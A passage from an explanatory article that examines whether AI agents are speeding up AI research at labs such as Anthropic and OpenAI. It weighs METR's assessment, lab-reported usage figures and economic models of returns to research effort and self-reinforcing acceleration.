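The historical estimates have the same weakness, since they come from years in which people did nearly all the research. Ho and Whitfill also warn that experiments won't settle the question if the standard equation is wrong. But a lab can repeat experiments with each new generation of agents. If the measured returns to labour and compute stayed the same through several generations, it would be more reasonable to expect them to hold for the next one. If they changed with each generation, even an accurate past estimate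 of r would be a poor guide to fully automated research.

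## Whether whole labs progress faster as they put in more

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how much work their agents do. Outsiders can compare these figures with how fast the companies' models improve. This comparison is cruder than a regression, but it covers the period when research effort grew fastest.

### What the labs put in

OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026, and the median researcher was using $600 worth of agents a day, but use had reached these levels only recently. In January the median researcher used agents only modestly, and until June the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked.

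eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio of 3.1 measures running time. It means that agents run for 24.8 hours for every eight hours of human work, including the time of subagents, which are started by other agents. Six hours spent on a failed attempt add as much to the total as six hours spent on a successful one.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where no AI is used, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction,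 and none had reached AL5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic calls the index a prototype. The company drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the work. A shared bias among those models towards rating Claude's contribution as leading could inflate the result. The index also counts only tasks that cross from AL3 to AL4, and a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks across that line at once.

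A rise from 1% to 26% is therefore a poor measure of how much more research gets done. Suppose the percentages are shares of human working time and tasks at AL4 no longer need human time. Staff could then put all their hours into the other 74% of the work and get 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much done. Supervision takes time, which lowers that figure, but AI also speeds up work at AL3, which raises it.

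### A test that runs out of room

Measuring the output is harder, because most tests of AI models have a maximum score. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares spending on AI research with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Yearly spending grew from $52 billion to $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi concludes that returns to research effort are diminishing.

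But no model can score above 100%, so the gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. Suppose a model starts at 60%, and its ratio of right to wrong answers grows 2.2-fold every year. Its score rises to 77%, 88%, 94% and 97% over the next four years. The yearly gain falls from about 17 points to about 3, even though the model improves at a constant rate by this measure. Steady progress would produce nearly the same pattern that El Louadi reports.

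The spending figures are also doubtful. They come partly from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in private companies, and investors' money pays for much besides research. The figure for 2025 is a projection. Returns may well have fallen over those years, but the MMLU scores would look much the same either way.

The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by jointly estimating the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models, so that harder tests can separate models with nearly perfect scores on easier ones. It still needs enough hard tests, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how Anthropic used the index for its Mythos Preview model, lists this as a limitation. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain, and different reasonable choices of benchmarks could make the model look stronger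 or weaker.

### The pace in 2026

Progress on the public index accelerated in 2024 and has since stayed at about 14 to 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, some straight and some accelerating, to four measures of capability, then compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

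For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff worked inside the company for 11 weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

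The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company would make almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Unreleased models account for part of the difference between this result and the public index. METR's data include three that finished training between July and October 2026. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model, to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with otherwise unchanged progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

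The estimate also depends on which companies are included. The public index follows the best model from any company, so a company that is catching up can improve faster than the index does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR says the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

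The analyst's choice of where to put the bend in the trend can change the answer even more. In April 2026 Anthropic calculated how much its progress had accelerated by the release of Mythos Preview. It found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast after the bend if the bend was at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 4.3 times as fast if it was at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview. A score that is 3 points too high raises the estimated slope by 18 points a year if the model came out two months after the bend, but by only 3 points a year if it came out a year after. METR had several more models and a longer period, yet its estimates still range from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable methods.

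### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A lab can improve its models faster for reasons unrelated to agents. When Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic attributed the upward bend in its index to advances by human researchers. In May, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute could also explain the bend, and that Anthropic might be unable to sustain such increases.

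METR's later findings make Todd's explanation less likely. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and says AI's contribution has grown over time. It also thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, which is compatible with Anthropic's earlier emphasis on human research.

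If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. That is close to the 1.77 that Kwa's calculation gives for Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. The match may be a coincidence, since neither number is precise and the code figure dates from the second quarter of 2026.

Employees give much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If their research output had risen twelvefold, the whole lab would be 3.9 times as fast, according to the formula Kwa uses. The staff may be overestimating, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Some of the gain may also have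 come too late to affect the models METR examined.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defends the redactions as necessary to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping other labs go faster. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

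### Anthropic's twofold test

The size of the acceleration matters in practice for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

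Anthropic's published assessments have moved towards this threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of its pace. According to Mowshowitz, its September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. Shortly before METR's report came out, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. These estimates cover different sets of models, so they don't prove that the pace itself rose between documents.

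Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold. The numbers are close enough that the answer depends on the policy's wording. METR's central estimate is 1.9, and the part due to AI is smaller. But under the policy, acceleration that Anthropic expects also counts, and AI need only be a plausible cause.

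The baseline is also debatable. METR compares recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, but Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Code since February of that year. If AI was already speeding up research during the baseline period, progress without AI would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the true acceleration is larger than 1.9.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands in relation to its policy.

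### Naam's case that little has changed

Two months before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam drew a more sceptical conclusion from the labs' data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his argument. OpenAI's records show agents completing only short pieces of the research process. Naam also expects each gain in AI capability to speed up research by less than the one before, while further progress requires ever more compute and money. He saw no sign that AI progress had accelerated, and calculated that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

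METR's findings contradict the claim that there was no acceleration, at least for Anthropic, but the evidence for them became public only after Naam wrote. In November he answered with newer data on work inside OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's benchmark had predicted.

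Naam thinks benchmarks make agents look too capable because they consist of tasks a computer can grade as right or wrong, while real research is messier. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so both could be correct. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast on problems with a clear answer and much more slowly on the rest of a researcher's work. Naam could not test this at Anthropic, which has published less detailed data on its internal tasks than OpenAI has.

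His comparison may understate how much the agents have improved, because researchers choose which tasks to give them. OpenAI reports that its staff now delegate longer and higher-level work. If these tasks are also harder than older tasks of the same length, success rates reflect only part of the improvement. Growth that is slow compared with a very fast forecast may also still be fast by other standards.

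### Why a steady pace can require more effort every year

A lab whose inputs grow quickly while its models improve steadily fits the standard equation. As improvements get harder to find, effort has to keep growing just to keep progress steady, so the rate of progress depends on how fast effort grows rather than on its amount.

A sudden increase in effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, effort and efficiency have both been growing threefold a year, and agents then double the lab's effective effort on top of its usual growth. Progress immediately becomes 41% faster than before, but the gain falls to about 20% after one year and about 11% after two. The software remains better than it would have been without the agents, but its rate of improvement gradually returns to normal.

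To make progress twice as fast permanently, the lab would have to double the growth rate of its effort, which in this example means increasing effort ninefold a year. METR's measurement covers about a year, which is too short to tell whether Anthropic's faster pace will last.

AI progress can accelerate even as returns to research effort diminish. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has become more expensive. They also estimate an economic model of AI-assisted research and conclude that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

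### Four reasons progress may lag behind inputs

At OpenAI, agent labour per researcher rose elevenfold while progress on the company's version of the index was perhaps a sixth faster than the public trend. Diminishing returns could explain this, but so could a limit elsewhere in the research process, the delay between research and finished models, or inputs that look larger than they are.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would help to test it |
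|---|---|---|
| Falling returns | Each improvement takes more work, even if staff, chips and agents all increase together | Total effort and measured gain for every improvement the lab adopts, over several generations of models |
| A limit elsewhere | Extra agents add little, but more of the scarce input adds a lot | Waiting times at each step, and the change in pace after the lab removes one limit |
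| Delay | Progress speeds up some months after inputs rise, even if inputs stop growing | Scores of internal models, dated by the end of their training |
| Overstated inputs | Agent hours and spending grow much faster than finished, useful work | Trials in which similar teams work with different amounts of agent help |

Delay probably explains part of the gap, since much of the research behind Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, must have come before the agents did most of their work. METR calls acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", because nobody can observe it until a model has the new abilities. If the models OpenAI finishes in the first half of 2027 still improve at about 16 points a year, delay will no longer explain much of the gap.

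The figures almost certainly overstate inputs too, because they count agents' hours regardless of how much the agents achieve. If a day of agent work were worth a day of human work, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would raise OpenAI's research labour to 4.1 times its old level. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. If a day of agent work were worth only a tenth of a day of human work, labour would rise by 31% and progress would be about 16% faster, which roughly matches the observed difference.

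A shortage of compute would explain the 16% speedup equally well. If an agent's day of work is worth half of a person's, labour rises to 2.55 times its old level, and an exponent on labour of 0.16 instead of 0.55 would still make progress 16% faster. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how much useful work OpenAI's agents finish or how much its pace responds to extra chips, and OpenAI has published neither.

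METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further progress. This counts against a hard limit, but smaller bottlenecks could still reduce the value of extra agents. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so other researchers can't assess how thoroughly METR could search for them.

Falling returns are the hardest of the four to isolate. A lab would first have to adjust its measure of inputs for the quality of the agents' work, match those inputs to the right generation of models and account for any shortage of chips or reviewers. It could learn more by holding its staff, agents and compute constant for a year. If returns were falling, progress would slow as improvements accumulated, but if delay were the main cause, work already under way would keep progress speeding up for some months.

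No frontier lab is likely to volunteer for this, and the interruptions of 2026 were too short to serve as a substitute. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer. Even if all of its progress had stopped for those two weeks, its models would have been only about 0.6 points lower on the index.

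## What these returns imply for a self-reinforcing acceleration

Until recently, labs increased their research effort by hiring people and buying chips. If AI systems do the research, improving the software also increases the effort, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which improve the software further. Such feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may differ because AI systems are taking over a growing share of the tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the process than the one before.

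The potential AI workforce is very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day. On the RE-Bench tasks, agents produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If an expert-level AI researcher needed that many for a day's work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. But it would have to stop using those chips to serve customers.

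### When the loop speeds up

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the effective labour they supply is proportional to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. The standard equation then becomes:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Here c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software quality doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. It also makes the next improvements harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, the extra labour outweighs the added difficulty and progress keeps speeding up. Progress continues at a constant rate if r is 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

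The assumption that labour is proportional to software quality is safest when A measures how efficiently a model runs, because doubling that efficiency lets a lab run twice as many copies. When A measures training efficiency, a doubling gives the lab a more capable model, not more copies. Chan and colleagues treat that model as worth twice as many researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could also be too cautious, because one brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

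### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with the average estimates for three fields of AI research, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

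4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on the parameters. The table shows the result for other values, all with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace after 17 months | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
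| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 10 times | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 3 times | 23 months |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 93% | 1.3 times | 5 years |
| 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 116% | 0.6 times | never |

With a λ of 0.8, chosen for illustration, each doubling takes 16% longer than the one before. The lab completes about three doublings in 17 months instead of nine, and by then its software is improving at 63% of the original pace.

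The first three rows have nearly the same r, yet the time to a tenfold pace ranges from 17 months to five years. This is because the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, while their ratio determines only whether progress accelerates. Historical data can at best be used to estimate the ratio, so they can't establish the 17-month figure even if the estimate of r is right. The slowest of the three cases also needs 33 doublings, a ten-billionfold gain in efficiency. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits, which could happen long before 33 doublings.

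A λ of 1.40 is doubtful, and both Ord and Tadepalli assume that λ can't exceed 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the pace would hardly change.

The example also assumes that AI systems already do all the research, that compute and data never run short, and that λ and β stay constant through nine doublings. Each assumption makes the projection faster. The corrected estimates of the return to labour with a fixed number of chips, roughly 0.6 to 1.15, mostly imply a slowdown. But the example starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

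### How strong the feedback is today

That calculation applies only once AI systems do all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a test that a lab can apply earlier. The test is whether AI systems could keep capabilities accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous growth.

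They split the feedback into three links and multiply them:

feedback strength = return to research × effort gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from efficiency

Progress accelerates on its own when the product of the links in the feedback loop is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set r, the return to research staff and compute combined, at 1 because training efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch index. Models gain about 6.5 points on it when training compute rises by a factor of 2.7, or 4.5 points per doubling. Assuming that a gain in efficiency helps as much as the same gain in compute, the last link, from efficiency to capability, is 6.5.

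The middle link then has to be at least 1/6.5, so each point on the index must raise research effort by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to a compounded 9% per point. The feedback strength is then about 0.56. For it to reach 1, the uplift over the same 16 points would have to be nearly twelvefold.

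Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only what people produce, and research needs compute too. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold uplift raises research effort 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

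Feedback can have a large effect even below the threshold. At a feedback strength of 0.56, a lab that permanently raised its other research inputs by 1% would eventually gain about 2.3% in efficiency, compared with 1% if AI did not contribute to research. At a strength of 0.31, which corresponds to 5% a point, the gain would be about 1.45%.

An average since early 2025 also hides any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI values the agents' work. But spending more on agents also raises research inputs, which lowers the measured return to research unless progress also speeds up.

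Taken at face value, the doubling in self-reported productivity between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model would pass the 15% test if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart on the index. The test is therefore very sensitive to what staff report.

### The data that labs could publish

Better data from the labs would replace several of these guesses. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is now growing. They also ask how each lab divides its research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public figures for the share spent on running agents. A breakdown of staff by seniority and role would also help.

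The middle link needs more direct evidence, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced, or a randomised trial in which some researchers get a better model than others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap substitute for experiments on the limits set by compute. A lab could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be opinions, but from people who make choices about staff and compute every week.

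Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making some of this reporting compulsory, because current rules either don't adequately cover AI use inside labs or don't specify what to report.

### Why a spurt can end

Even a feedback strength above 1 might not last, because AI may speed up only some parts of model development. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half the total compute. If AI reduces one's compute use to almost nothing, total efficiency doubles and then stops rising until AI improves the other process too. Some processes also have little room to improve. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that level off in this way, especially where results are easy to check.

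Progress could also accelerate in a narrow set of abilities. AI systems might become much better at optimising training code, which is enough to sustain the feedback loop, but improve much less at work that is harder to check. Efficiency would then rise ever faster with little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover a method, such as learning from far fewer examples, that broadened the progress.

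### Separating efficiency from capability

Tadepalli divides research into tasks, so many weak researchers no longer count as equal to a few strong ones. In his model, capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a chip produces on those tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything back. The highest possible research output, even with unlimited AI labour, is:

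ceiling = L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, output can reach at most about 6 times what people produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), the limits would be 2 and 10 times.

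If only capability improves, the lab has to spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks. It can use that labour more flexibly, but the number of automated researchers doesn't grow, so progress eventually slows because ideas get harder to find.

The return on efficiency is 1.07, close to the borderline. To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Based on the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

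Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. In another 37%, only the return for efficiency was not above 1. Efficiency's return was above 1 in 56% of all the simulations. Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is less secure than the simulations suggest. METR chose its 96 tasks to test models, and they may include fewer long, open-ended problems than a lab's actual research. At the low end of his range for how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, the return on capability falls from 3.45 to about 1.4. If progress on some tasks also couldn't make up for a lack of progress on others, the return would be about 0.5, and capability would become a tighter limit than efficiency.

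The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, which could stop an acceleration even if both conditions held. It also treats AI judgement better than that of the best researchers only as greater efficiency, and assumes AI never fully automates research. If it did, no human-only tasks would remain, so only the efficiency condition would matter, as in the example by Chan and colleagues.

### Feedback through other industries

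A lab's software can also improve because of progress elsewhere. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors. Advances in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

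An acceleration is therefore possible even if software research alone has returns below 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a version of this model in which the strengths of the feedback loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, loops through revenue, chips and data would have to supply the other 0.44 for the total to reach 1. Part of this already happens within individual companies, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

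These loops take longer, because companies have to build data centres and chip factories before the money becomes computing power. Local opposition can delay them further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by The Economist that opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

### The time each round takes

When r is above 1, software quality becomes infinite on a particular date under the standard equation. In the example by Chan and colleagues, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months. Nobody in the field seems to expect this to happen literally, and Ord shows that the result depends on treating improvement as continuous.

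In practice, AI improves in rounds, with each system helping to build the next. If the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, never falls below some minimum, a lab can complete only a limited number of rounds by any given date. Because each round can add only a finite improvement, AI capability can't become infinite by then, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. If the first took a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, all of them would finish within two years. Ord considers such shrinking highly unlikely. In his model, a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, a result that is a rare special case in the continuous equations.

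The projection by Chan and colleagues hits this limit well before it reaches infinity. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while large training runs can take three months or more. Efficiency rises about fourteenfold in the projection's last three months, so if every round included a three-month training run, a single round would have to produce that entire gain. A lab could shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving an existing model with post-training, or by using efficiency gains to train faster, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go.

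Ord expects an explosion, if one happens, to pass through several phases. Progress starts as exponential, at a rate set by the speed of human research. As AI shortens the rounds, the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress may become exponential again at a much higher rate. It then levels off as AI approaches some limit.

This also makes early measurements harder to interpret. Ord argues that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. A strength above 1 on the test by Cunningham and colleagues would be evidence of an explosion, but the returns could weaken later. Ord suggests requiring labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

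### Whether automation outruns falling returns

Many researchers took the possibility of self-reinforcing acceleration seriously before the recent data appeared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers whether, once AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The typical answer was a 41–60% chance that this argument was broadly correct, much as in earlier surveys. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute, which combines hardware with efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

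Those who expect automation to more than offset falling returns base their case mainly on how quickly AI is taking over research. Chan and colleagues find a coherent path to an explosion that fits the available evidence, and they think the productivity gains from newer systems are approaching the level it would require. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks which resist automation don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of other tasks advances fast enough. In this view, past returns to human research are a poor guide to the returns from a workforce that grows whenever its own software improves.

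Others expect a one-time gain. Agents might run out of improvements they can make, as they have in some tests, or compute might run short. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", which would make the supply of good data the limit. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill say the evidence for any one of these obstacles is not overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

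A one-time gain could still be large. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 1.01, and that automation suddenly makes a lab's effective labour ten times larger. Progress immediately becomes 6.3 times as fast. If a shortage of people or chips then stops effort from growing, the pace returns to its old level in about four months, and the lab makes a year's worth of progress in that time. If the AI workforce instead keeps growing in proportion to software quality, r is still below 1 and the pace falls, but it takes two years to return to its old level. By then the lab has made nearly five years' worth of progress.
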